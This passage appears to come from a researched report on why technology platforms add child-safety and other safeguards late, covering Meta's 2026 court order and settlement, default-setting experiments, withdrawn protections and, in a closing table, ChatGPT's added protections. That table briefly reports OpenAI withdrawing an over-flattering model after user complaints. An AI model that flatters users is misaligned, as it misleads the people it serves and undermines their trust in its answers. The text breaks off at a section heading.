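A law can last longer than a public outcry and applies to many companies at once. The main evidence that laws trigger late safeguards is Wood's count of 128 child-safety changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and early 2024. Forty-two of the changes came in 2021, the year the UK's design code took full effect, compared with an average of about 14 a year over the rest of the period.

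The types of change are better evidence than the total number. The code requires high privacy by default, and default protections increased most clearly. The four companies announced 12 of them from 2017 to 2020, or three a year, and 25 in 2021, mostly in the summer and early autumn. The code took full effect that September. In July, for example, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s, and for under-18s in some countries. Growing public concern about children online could explain a gradual rise in safeguards of all kinds, but it explains a sudden rise in the kind the code required less convincingly.

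Advertising is a second close match. All four companies restricted targeted adverts for children in 2021 and had stopped basing them on profiling by 2023, shortly before the EU's Digital Services Act banned the practice on all platforms. A scandal at one company would not easily explain why all four did this.

Wood counted each change in an announcement separately, so a package like Google's in August 2021 adds several to the total, although it may have come from a single decision. Snap made most of its changes in 2023, even though the code had applied to it since 2021, but it made only 11 changes in all, too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

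Another review, by the digital media and child development institute Children and Screens, found 91 product and policy changes following the UK code across YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search. The changes covered age-appropriate design, time management, privacy and data, and safety and well-being. The review doesn't independently confirm Wood's count, because it covers many of the same services and Wood used it to add a few changes he had missed. It also can't show whether changes became more frequent after the code, because it counts only those that followed it.

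The companies' own explanations give little evidence that laws prompted the changes. Wood found five references to specific laws in their announcements. Four were to the Digital Services Act, one was to an EU directive on audiovisual media, and none were to the UK code. The companies presented the changes as their own initiatives, although Google mentioned new regulations in general terms in its August 2021 announcement.

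Wood suggests that companies avoid crediting a law for their safeguards because this might encourage governments to pass more laws. He may well be right, but a company that acted for its own reasons wouldn't mention a law either, so we can't tell from a company's silence whether a law prompted its safeguard.

### What timing can prove

A scandal can't have caused a safeguard that came before it. Twitter's iPhone app, for example, had a report button several weeks before the threats against Caroline Criado-Perez. This test doesn't work for laws, because companies often act before a law takes effect.

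A very short gap between an event and a safeguard can also be evidence that the event did not cause the safeguard. For example, the Indian government sent its second notice to WhatsApp on the day the company announced its forwarding limits. But some safeguards are quick to build, such as Facebook's News Feed controls, which took three days.

Even when a safeguard follows a scandal after a plausible gap, the timing may be a coincidence if the company changes its product often. Meta announced 61 child-safety changes in the seven and a quarter years that Wood studied, or about 0.7 a month. If they had come one at a time and at random, the chance of at least one in any given month would be 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. Some announcements contained several changes, which lowers the chance. With an average of two changes per announcement, it would be about 30%. An announcement within a month of a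 scandal is therefore weak evidence that the scandal prompted it, unless the change dealt with the problem that the scandal had exposed.

Several triggers may also push a company toward the same change. In January 2024 Meta turned off messages to teenagers on Instagram from anyone they didn't follow or weren't connected to. Wood links this to the UK's Online Safety Act, passed a few months earlier, and to the Digital Services Act, which was about to apply in full. But New Mexico had sued Meta on 5 December 2023, partly over the sexual exploitation of children by adults who contacted them on its platforms, and a large group of other states had also sued that year. Any of these could have led to the change, or Meta could have been working on it already.

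Where a change applies can help identify its cause. If a company adds a safeguard only in the countries that require it, the law is the likely reason. A worldwide change is harder to interpret, because one country's law may still have caused it if the company finds it simpler to run a single version of its product. Wood wants companies to state which countries each change covers. Internal records would be better evidence, but few companies answered his requests for information.

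### Meta's court order and settlement

In August 2026 Meta became subject to two sets of court-enforced safeguards, so the reasons for them are on public record. The first came from New Mexico, where a jury in March had found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also contributed to a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole public. His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), compares Facebook and Instagram to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change how both platforms treat under-18s.

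The second set came from the case brought by the other states. In July, Meta had asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency order to stop the trial, according to MediaPost's *Meta Petitions Court To Halt States' Addiction Lawsuit* (2026). The trial began on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). A judge had approved the agreement by the day after Meta settled, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

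The table compares the main terms for under-18s. The settlement terms come from Meta's account and from *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

| Feature | New Mexico order | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month across both platforms | Two hours a day across both platforms, unless a parent lifts it |
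| Night | No notifications from 10pm to 7am | No notifications from 10pm to 7am, and no access to feeds from midnight to 6am unless a parent allows it |
| School hours | No notifications from 8am to 3pm | No notifications from 8am to 3pm |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them | Hidden |
| Autoplay | No change | On, but a teenager or parent can turn it off |
| Personalised feed | No change | On, but a teenager or parent can choose a feed without it |
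| Duration | Five years | Ten years for most terms |

Both sets of rules let through some notifications, such as messages from friends.

The New Mexico ruling shows why a lawsuit may produce different safeguards from a law. The First Judicial District Court found that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms encourage problematic use by teenagers, but did not order Meta to change them. Meta was the only company before the court, so its competitors could have kept the same features. Judge Biedscheid also thought that restrictions might violate Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech, because these features determine how users see other people's posts. He concluded that rules for the whole industry had to come from legislators or regulators.

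Biedscheid also concluded that COPPA, the children's privacy law, prevented him from ordering Meta to request personal data from children, even to check their age. He instead adopted measures that Meta had proposed, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". The order applies only in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline for making the changes, and the company has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

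The states in the main settlement with Meta will receive at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if other platforms agree to similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). If they do, Meta's daily limit would fall to one hour, and its night-time block would run from 10pm to 7am. The states therefore have a financial reason to seek similar deals with TikTok and YouTube. Meta also has a financial reason to want these deals, since its teenage users could otherwise move to platforms without these limits. It has publicly urged both companies to adopt them.

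Meta also had a strong financial reason to settle. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta could have faced up to $200 billion in penalties if it had lost. The settlement costs about 9% of that. Settling would therefore be cheaper on average if Meta's chance of losing the full $200 billion was above 9%, or if its chance of losing $60 billion was above 30%. This comparison leaves out the income Meta may lose from teenagers spending less time on its platforms, and the advantage of spreading the payments over ten years.

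The lawsuit almost certainly led to the two-hour limit and the night-time block, since both are terms of an agreement that a court can enforce. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Meta has said the safeguards will apply only in the United States. If Meta had chosen them for their own sake, it would have had less reason to leave out teenagers in other countries. In its announcement, Meta nevertheless describes the agreement as "building on our longstanding efforts", although it had tried to stop the trial a month earlier.

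It is less clear whether lawsuits prompted the protections that Meta already had. Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, after the states had sued. These accounts are private by default and limit who can contact a teenager. Meta attributes them to listening to parents and experts. Biedscheid wrote that Meta had made "significant improvements" for teenagers during the New Mexico case, but he did not say that the case had caused them. His order forbids Meta from weakening these protections in New Mexico for five years without the state's agreement or the court's permission.

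The trial evidence also shows that Meta knew about some of the problems long before the courts acted. According to an internal document from June 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them. Meta added protections for teenagers over the following years, but in August 2026 the New Mexico First Judicial District Court still considered it necessary to ban Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult with no connection to them.

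## Why some protections are present at launch

Spam filters, fraud checks and app reviews mostly arrived with their products or within about a year, far sooner than Twitter's report button or Google's SafeSearch default for teenagers. Companies may have added the later safeguards late because they had little to gain from adding them sooner, or because nobody foresaw the harm. Comparing early and late cases helps to distinguish these explanations.

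### Four early protections

When Google announced Gmail on 1 April 2004, it promised vigorous spam filtering, according to Internet News' *Google Testing Free Webmail*. That day, the developer Simon Willison (2004) included "Decent spam filtering, obviously" in his wish list for the service, in *1GB of webmail from Google*. Email was decades old, and its users already knew about spam. A service that let it through would have lost users to Yahoo and Hotmail. Google still improved Gmail's spam protection after launch, according to *Welcome to the Official Gmail Blog* (Kee, 2007).

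PayPal, which let people send money by email, launched in late 1999 with little protection against fraud. In the founders' talk *Coping with Fraud* (Stanford eCorner, 2004), one of them recalls a warning that PayPal would be overwhelmed by chargebacks, which are card payments that a bank reverses after a dispute. The founders had never heard of chargebacks. When none arrived in the first six months, they concluded that people were fundamentally good, but chargebacks usually take slightly longer than that to appear. By June 2000, PayPal was losing about $12 million a month to fraud.

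PayPal then made fraud detection its main research project. Fraud fell from well over 1% of payments at its peak to about 0.37% at the end of 2001, when the average for online payments was about 1%. PayPal had to act because it covered much of the fraud losses itself. In the first quarter of 2001 it set aside $3.1 million for transaction losses, or 22% of its revenue, according to its quarterly report. It also depended on the card networks. In late 2000 MasterCard threatened to cut PayPal off unless it changed some of its practices, according to a filing quoted in ruk.ca's *More on PayPal*.

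PayPal's fraud checks protected PayPal first and harmed some honest users. Salon (2001) reported complaints about locked accounts and unjustified chargebacks. PayPal admitted mistakes but said aggressive checks were necessary.

Apple has reviewed every app since its App Store opened in 2008. Customers would have blamed Apple for an app that crashed their phone or infected it with a virus, and they already knew about viruses from personal computers. Reviews slow developers down, but developers had good reason to accept them because Apple had already sold millions of iPhones. The reviewers did worse with privacy. For example, they missed that Path uploaded users' contacts, which didn't stop the phone from working.

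Facebook at first accepted only people with a Harvard email address, and then expanded to other colleges. This made it harder for outsiders to join under a false identity. The check cost almost nothing, and exclusivity was probably part of the site's appeal, so safety may not have been the main reason for it. Facebook dropped the restriction in September 2006, when it wanted the general public to join.

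### What separates early from late

The table compares these four protections with three late ones from earlier sections. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Safeguard | Arrival | Company bore much of the harm? | Harm stopped the product working? | Outside rules already applied? | Slowed growth? | Harm foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter | Launch | Yes, by losing users | Yes | No | No | Yes |
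| PayPal's fraud checks | About a year | Yes | Yes | Yes, from card networks | A little | Yes, though the founders missed it |
| Apple's app review | Launch | Partly | Sometimes | No | A little | Yes |
| Facebook's college addresses | Launch | No | No | No | Not at first | Partly |
| Twitter's report button | 7 years | No | Not for most users | No | No | Yes |
| WhatsApp's forwarding limits | Up to 9 years | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
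| SafeSearch on for teenagers | 21 years | No | No | Not until about 2021 | A little | Yes |

Companies mostly acted early when they bore much of the harm themselves or when the harm stopped the product from working. The exception is Facebook's college rule, which cost the company almost nothing. Whether the harm was foreseeable distinguishes early from late action less well, because Twitter could have expected threats and Google knew that teenagers used its search engine. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, though.

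Cash machines are a better comparison, because banks in different countries used similar technology under different rules. When a bank disputed a customer's claim of fraud, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where it was almost impossible to meet. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* reports that banks in those three countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but the result fits a wider finding in *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) that systems often fail because the organisations defending them don't bear the full cost of failure.

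A law that already applies can also produce a protection at launch, but that protection may be weak. Instagram's terms barred under-13s because of COPPA, yet the company didn't ask new users for their birthday for nine years. Copyright law gave YouTube a stronger reason to act, but its Content ID system still took two years.

Growth matters because many safeguards restrict what people can do. Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, says that many executives see safety work as hindering the product, since it blocks accounts, disables adverts and slows development. Evans (2025), in *Advancing Trust & Safety*, argues that companies therefore prefer measures that don't reduce user numbers, such as parental controls, to ones that do, such as removing underage users.

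Investors seem to have similar priorities. Meta's shares lost a quarter of their value in a day in February 2022, after Facebook reported its first fall in daily users. They had risen slightly on the day in 2021 when the whistleblower Frances Haugen told the US Senate about the company's safety failings. Evans's comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Meta also gave a weak revenue forecast in February 2022, and newspapers had covered Haugen's documents before she testified.

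### A model of the decision

A simple model combines these factors. Suppose a company about to launch a product can add a safeguard now or wait. Adding it now costs *c* + *f*, where *c* is the cost of building it and *f* is the value of the growth it prevents.

If the company waits, the harm occurs with probability *p* and does damage worth *L*, of which the company pays a share *s*. A court, regulator or public outcry may also force the company to add the safeguard later, with probability *q*. Building it then costs *r* times as much, because engineers have to change a finished product. The expected cost of waiting is *s* × *p* × *L* + *q* × (*r* × *c* + *f*).

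As an example, let *c* = 1, *f* = 4, *p* = 0.3, *L* = 50, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, with the costs in millions of dollars. The table shows the result for a company that pays for 5% of the harm, a company that pays for half, and society, which bears all of it.

| Cost ($ million) | Company pays 5% | Company pays 50% | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting: expected harm | 0.75 | 7.5 | 15 |
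| Waiting: expected cost of adding the safeguard later | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Waiting: total | 4.25 | 11 | 18.5 |

A company that pays for 5% of the harm saves $0.75 million by waiting, while society loses $13.5 million. The loss to society may be larger, because competitors would gain some of the growth the company would lose by not waiting. But the model assumes that the safeguard prevents all of the harm, which few safeguards do.

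With the other numbers unchanged, the company acts now if it pays more than 10% of the harm. A company that pays only 5% would also act now if it lost less than $2.5 million in growth, or if the chance of being forced to act later were above 61%. A law already in force works mainly by raising that chance.

The model assumes that lost growth costs the same at launch as later, but growth at launch is often worth more. People join the network that their friends use, so an early lead can decide which company wins the market. Anderson argues that this makes it rational to ship a flawed product quickly and fix it by the third version. If the safeguard would cost $4 million in growth at launch but only $1 million later, waiting costs the company that pays 5% of the harm $2.75 million. Acting at launch would be cheaper only if the company paid more than 20% of the harm.

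### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology at Aston University, blamed late controls on a lack of knowledge. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in 1980, in a passage that Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

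In the model, a company that can't foresee a harm underestimates *p*. Suppose it would pay half the damage and believes the chance of harm is 2% when it is really 30%. Waiting then appears to cost $4 million, less than the $5 million cost of acting now, so the company launches without the safeguard. To an outsider, it looks just like a company that knows the risk and expects others to pay for the damage.

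In the model, a harm is also harder to correct when the company learns about it late. Adding the safeguard costs $7 million after launch instead of $5 million before. A company that discovers the true risk after launch will add the safeguard voluntarily only if it pays for more than about 23% of the harm, compared with 10% before launch. A company that pays for 15% would have protected its users from the start if it had known the risk, but after launch it waits until someone forces it to act.

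*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is less severe when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. Regulators can often predict the pollution from a new kind of factory because they already understand the chemicals. Harm that depends on how people respond, such as the effect of smartphones on teenagers' social lives, is much harder to predict. Spam, card fraud and viruses were familiar before Gmail, PayPal and the App Store launched, and some kinds of misuse were familiar to AI developers who built filters before release. WhatsApp would have found it harder to predict that forwarded rumours would lead to mob killings.

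But familiar harms don't always lead to early safeguards. According to the same article, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. People can also take precautions against risks they understand poorly. Nuclear power stations have several layers of protection against accidents that engineers can't fully predict, partly because people dread those accidents and a small number of expert organisations run the plants.

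Collingridge also proposed ways to soften the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling think, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that later writers have neglected them. He suggested, for example, favouring technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available. A platform could apply this by building an adjustable forwarding limit into its app before it needs one. If that cut *r* from 3 to 1, adding the safeguard later would cost $5 million instead of $7 million. However, for the company that pays 5%, the cost of waiting would also fall, from $4.25 million to $3.25 million, making waiting more attractive. Easy correction therefore works best when a regulator or court is ready to demand it.

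### Evidence that separates incentives from ignorance

Ignorance and weak incentives would both lead a company to launch a product without protection, but a company with weak incentives would carry on as before once it learned of the harm. PayPal is a good example of ignorance. It had every reason to prevent fraud but failed to see it coming, and it acted within months of noticing the losses.

After EPIC's public warning in 2008, Facebook took nearly six years to announce that it would stop giving apps most data about users' friends. Ignorance might explain why apps had this access at first, but it is a poor explanation for such a long delay.

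Internal documents disclosed in lawsuits can show when a company knew about a problem that outsiders couldn't see. But the document about "groomers" in the New Mexico case dates from 2019, so it doesn't show that anyone foresaw the problem when Instagram launched in 2010.

Warnings also look more convincing in hindsight. Employees of a large company raise many concerns, and lawyers quote the ones that came true. If staff gave 50 warnings and two proved right, managers who ignored those two may have had no good way to pick them out. Better evidence comes from documents in which managers accept that a harm is real and compare it with the cost of prevention.

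In late 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents of this kind, in articles reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents discuss identity checks for all advertisers, a safeguard against fraud that Meta still lacked in most countries. Meta estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion to introduce, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, a share equal to $7.9 billion in 2024. It expected fines for scam adverts to be no more than $1 billion.

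These figures fit the model. Staff thought Meta could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks, so acting late would cost little extra. Over the first year, acting now would cost up to $9.9 billion, while waiting would cost $1 billion and carry a risk of being forced to spend the $9.9 billion anyway. Waiting has the lower expected cost unless the chance of being forced is above about 90%.

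The calculation for society is different, because only Meta loses when fraudsters stop paying it for adverts. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the adverts that looked most like scams, and fraudsters probably wouldn't pay that much unless they took more from their victims. In Meta's own tests, identity checks reduced scam adverts by up to 29%. If losses fell by the same share, victims worldwide would save at least $2 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of introducing the checks within about a year. This rough estimate leaves out the costs to honest advertisers.

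Meta lacked these checks even though it knew about them. It had required political advertisers to prove their identity since 2018, and Google had announced checks for all its advertisers in 2020. In November 2024, Meta staff described such checks as "commonly understood to be effective". According to the documents, Meta nevertheless chose a "reactive only" approach and accepted universal checks only where the law required them.

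Meta disputes this account. A spokesman said the documents gave a selective view, the company had no policy of acting only when forced, and other measures did more to reduce scams. He also said advertisers Meta considers verified now bring in 70% of its revenue. Meta's own staff made the cost estimates, and they had no obvious reason to make the company look bad. Still, the leaked documents may well be selective, and a complete set might make Meta look better.

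Taiwan is a useful test because Meta's incentives changed there while its knowledge stayed much the same. Regulators first asked Meta to verify financial advertisers and gave it extra time, but were not satisfied with the result. In 2024 they demanded that Meta verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline.

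Making platforms pay victims could have a similar effect, as making US banks pay did for cash machines. Meta estimated that possible European and British rules of this kind could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is close to its estimate of the cost of worldwide identity checks, which would remove only part of the liability.

Incentives also affect how much a company knows. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages a week, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Reviewing more reports would have cost money and produced more evidence of the problem. If a lawsuit turns up no internal warnings, the company may have been unable to foresee the harm, or it may have chosen not to investigate.

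## Whether late safeguards work and last

A company under pressure to add a safeguard can still choose its form. It can add a tool that few users will turn on, or a default protection that covers everyone, and it can later weaken or remove either one.

### Defaults on a mock platform

Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17 scrolled through an imitation social media feed. After the sixth post, they saw a message saying that their settings had changed, with an invitation to take a look. The settings for location sharing, suggested contacts and direct messages were at their most protective level, and participants could change any of them.

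About three-quarters of the participants opened the settings, and 92% of those left every protection on. About 6% of all participants changed anything. DSIT reports that 95% kept their defaults overall, which includes people who never opened the settings.

Many participants seem to have kept the settings out of inertia. Among those who changed nothing, 64% of adults and fewer than half of the children understood what the settings did. Some participants saw warnings about turning protections off, or had to confirm each change. These steps made no measurable difference, but so few people changed anything that a small effect would have been hard to detect.

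The mock platform had no messaging and no way to share posts, so participants lost nothing by leaving the protections on. On a real platform, a teenager who wants strangers to find their videos has a reason to turn them off.

People kept defaults less often in earlier trials, where the setting affected what they would see. In one, adults signing up to a mock platform chose how much sensitive content to allow. When the platform pre-selected the option to reduce it, 42% kept that option, according to Ofcom. When it pre-selected neither option, 24% chose to reduce sensitive content, and when it pre-selected "all content types", only 15% did. The protective default nearly tripled that share, but most people still rejected it. In a similar trial with teenagers, nearly 70% kept a pre-selected setting that stopped recommendations of harmful content, compared with about 50% who chose it when nothing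 was pre-selected.

The UK government cites the 95% figure to argue that its planned midnight curfew need not be compulsory for 16- and 17-year-olds. But a curfew blocks something teenagers want at the moment they want it, so more of them will probably turn it off than changed a setting in Ofcom's mock feed.

DSIT also cites an April 2025 Meta announcement as evidence that children typically leave default protections on. Instagram's Teen Accounts are a poor test because under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions. A high retention rate there would partly reflect how many parents refused or were never asked, and it would leave out teenagers who had registered as adults.

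### How few people turn tools on

Lawsuits in the United States have revealed how many people use Meta's and Snap's optional tools. These include Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects figures for Meta from court filings. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *New KGI Report Finds US Litigation Reveals Gaps* gives a figure for Snapchat, and SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports others that jurors saw in August 2026.

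| Tool | Share using it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Parental supervision on Facebook | 0.15% of minors | Chapman and Steinberg |
| Parental supervision on Snapchat | 0.33% of teenagers | Knight-Georgetown Institute |
| Parental supervision on Instagram | 0.38% of US youth users, March 2025 | Chapman and Steinberg |
| Take a Break on Instagram | 0.4% of teenagers | Chapman and Steinberg |
| Take a Break on Instagram | 1.8% | SBS |
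| Quiet Mode on Instagram | 8.7% | SBS |

The two figures for Take a Break may refer to different dates or groups of users. Lawyers suing the companies had a reason to cite low numbers, but even the highest figure in the table is below 10%.

In December 2021, the day before Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified to Congress, Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set Take a Break reminders kept them on. If 1.8% of teenagers had set them, only about 1.6% of all teenagers still had them on. Mosseri admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed the low uptake. He also said that usage had increased a great deal since then because Meta turned the feature on by default in Teen Accounts in 2024.

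Before launching Take a Break as an optional tool, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on the reminders and that the tool would not affect revenue or the time people spent on Instagram. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the team had asked to turn it on automatically for younger teenagers. Managers refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", according to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026). The metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products. Similarly, TikTok's leaders at first allowed new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5%, according to Chapman and Steinberg.

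A default setting reaches far more people than an optional tool, even if many turn it off. Out of 1,000 teenagers, a tool with 1.8% uptake would cover 18. A default would cover almost 700 if teenagers kept it as often as they did in Ofcom's earlier trial.

A safeguard that reaches a teenager may still not help, since anyone can ignore a reminder. YouTube's staff wrote in 2025 that they "don't know if" its break and bedtime reminders "work", because they had not looked into it closely. Some evidence supports stronger limits. In a UK government pilot, about 300 teenagers spent four weeks with either a curfew from 9pm to 7am, a 15-minute daily limit for each app, no social media apps or no restriction. Those with the curfew said they had more time to sleep, although their daytime use changed little. These were the impressions of teenagers and their parents, who knew which restriction they were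 testing, so the real effect may be smaller.

### The largest companies shift to tools

Wood's second study recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026, according to the 5Rights Foundation. At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, default protections made up about half of all changes from 2017 to 2024, but user tools, mainly parental controls, were the largest category from 2024 to 2026. On the other platforms, defaults remained the most common change, largely because many of those platforms introduced age checks.

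Wood warns that the shift moves responsibility for safety onto children. The uptake figures support this concern, since a parental control that fewer than one teenager in 200 uses changes nothing for almost all teenagers. LSE notes that independent auditors have published little about how many people use these tools or whether they work.

The study counted new changes, so its figures do not show that the four companies removed their existing defaults. Posos Devrani suggests that the largest companies had already built their main defaults and then turned to measures that are easier to announce and harder to verify. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* offers a less charitable explanation: companies left in place the defaults that are risky for children but profitable for themselves. Autoplay and personalised feeds fit this description, because they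 were still on by default for teenagers when Meta settled with the states in 2026.

Regulators can still get these companies to change their default settings. In May 2026 Ofcom announced that Snap, Meta and Roblox had agreed to measures against grooming, including tighter defaults for children's contacts.

### The 2025 test of Instagram

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested Instagram's protections for teenagers in March, June and July 2025. Fairplay published the results in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), together with groups that campaign for stricter laws. The researchers tested 47 of the 53 safety features listed on Meta's website, leaving out four that had little to do with safety and two they could not test reliably.

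For each of the other 47, they created accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent or someone trying to reach the teenager. They then recorded the screen while acting out a situation in which the feature should have worked.

| Rating | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to evade in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Worked, but with a serious limitation, such as being off by default | 9 (19%) |
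| Green | Worked as described | 8 (17%) |

In March, an adult's account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, although Meta had said this was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed the flaw later. A filter for offensive words let one test account send another an abusive message without a warning. Instagram also encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, and those adults could then message them.

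Nine of the features with a red rating never appeared during the tests, and the researchers concluded that Meta had probably discontinued them. Discontinuing a feature did not always leave teenagers worse off. Fairplay counts Take a Break as discontinued, but Teen Accounts have a similar reminder after 60 minutes, which is probably what Mosseri was referring to in court. More than half of the remaining 38 features also failed.

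The three-minute rule is strict, because a feature that a determined teenager can evade may still protect those who don't try to, just as weak age checks deter some children. The ratings also give a minor feature the same weight as a major one, and the researchers did not measure how often teenagers came to harm. But their tests showed whether the features worked as Meta described.

Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative" and said it misstated how the tools work and how millions of parents and teenagers use them, according to TribLive. Millions of people can still be a small share of users on platforms as large as Meta's.

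Fairplay also cites Meta's estimates that fewer than 1% of users report their harmful experiences and only 2% of those who do get help, so at most about 2 in 10,000 people with a harmful experience get help by reporting it. One difficulty is that more than 90% of the material users report as bullying breaks none of Meta's rules. A remark that looks friendly to a moderator may be cruel to someone who knows the background. Letting the victim block the sender immediately would help without requiring a moderator to decide who was right.

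### Safeguards that companies withdrew

Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022 and made deep cuts to its moderation staff. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) argues that his example encouraged Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to make smaller cuts. Repeated layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies also reduced the number of people doing this work. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It also loosened its hate speech rules to allow some previously banned attacks on women, immigrants and transgender people.

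Specific events can also prompt platforms to withdraw safeguards. Conservative politicians in the United States had spent years accusing platforms of censorship. According to a Platformer article that is openly critical of the companies, Meta changed its speech rules to win favour with the newly re-elected President Trump. Meta instead said that its rules had become too restrictive and that its systems were removing too many harmless posts.

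Meta's argument has some force. Moderation software, like search filters, overblocks because the material it targets is rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, software that removes 90% of those posts and 1% of the others will remove about 11 harmless posts for every one that breaks the rule.

This is a good argument for dropping some automated removals or improving appeals, but a weaker one for employing fewer moderators, who can correct the software's mistakes. It also doesn't explain why X stopped working with the company that had supplied its software for detecting child abuse material. X said it would use its own technology instead. NBC reported in June 2025 that hundreds of posts an hour on X were advertising such material for sale. The timing suggests that the change made the problem worse but doesn't prove it.

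### What keeps a safeguard in place

Trust and safety staff told Platformer that their daily work had changed little despite the cuts, because new laws required their companies to protect children. They were still setting up age checks and building software to detect grooming. The measures Meta withdrew in the United States dealt mostly with what adults could say, which American law leaves largely to the companies. This difference suggests that the law helped keep the child-safety work going. Public opinion may have helped too, since few politicians openly oppose protecting children.

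Cost also affects whether a safeguard lasts. Once engineers have built a forwarding limit or a report button, it costs little to keep, while moderators and fact-checkers have to be paid every year. WhatsApp kept its forwarding limits although no law required them. Twitter's report button remained after many of the people who handled the reports had left, so a safeguard can stay in place while the protection it provides weakens. Facebook's 2006 News Feed controls were also cheap to maintain, but they limited sharing, and Facebook removed them in 2009.

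Habit keeps users on a protective default, but the company can still change it. In Ofcom's trial of sensitive-content settings, 88% of adults kept their initial setting, whichever it was, when a later message invited them to switch. If a company replaces a protective default with a permissive one, most users will probably accept that too.

Meta's settlement with the states bars it from dropping the daily limit or the night-time block while the agreement lasts. Parents can lift both, but most will probably leave them on, since so few have used Instagram's supervision tools. The feed without personalised recommendations will probably reach far fewer teenagers, because it is optional.

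The court's order gave Meta six months to make the product changes (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026), so it is too early to measure their effect. An independent auditor will check compliance for five years, as EPIC notes, while most of the terms last for ten. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can examine Meta's internal data but that most of the auditor's recommendations will not be binding. The states will probably have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, which would prevent parents from judging the results themselves.

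Competition could also weaken the protections. Even if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules and Meta tightens its limits in return, a new rival could undo them by attracting at least 5 million teenagers who use it for half an hour a day over four months.

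## Protections added to chatbots and image generators

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The chatbot had filters against some misuse, but no parental controls, no separate mode for teenagers and no setting to stop a user's chats from being used to train later models. Google had made SafeSearch the default for teenagers the year before, and Instagram was already making young users' new accounts private, so OpenAI had examples to copy. It added its own versions over the next four years.

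| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Lag since launch | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A setting that keeps chats out of training | 5 months | An order from Italy's privacy regulator |
| April 2025 | Withdrawal of an over-flattering model | Days after that model's release | Users' complaints |
| September 2025 | Parental controls | 34 months | The Raine family's lawsuit |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | 38 months | More lawsuits from families |
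| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | 45 months | Florida's lawsuit |

### From Italy's order to parental controls

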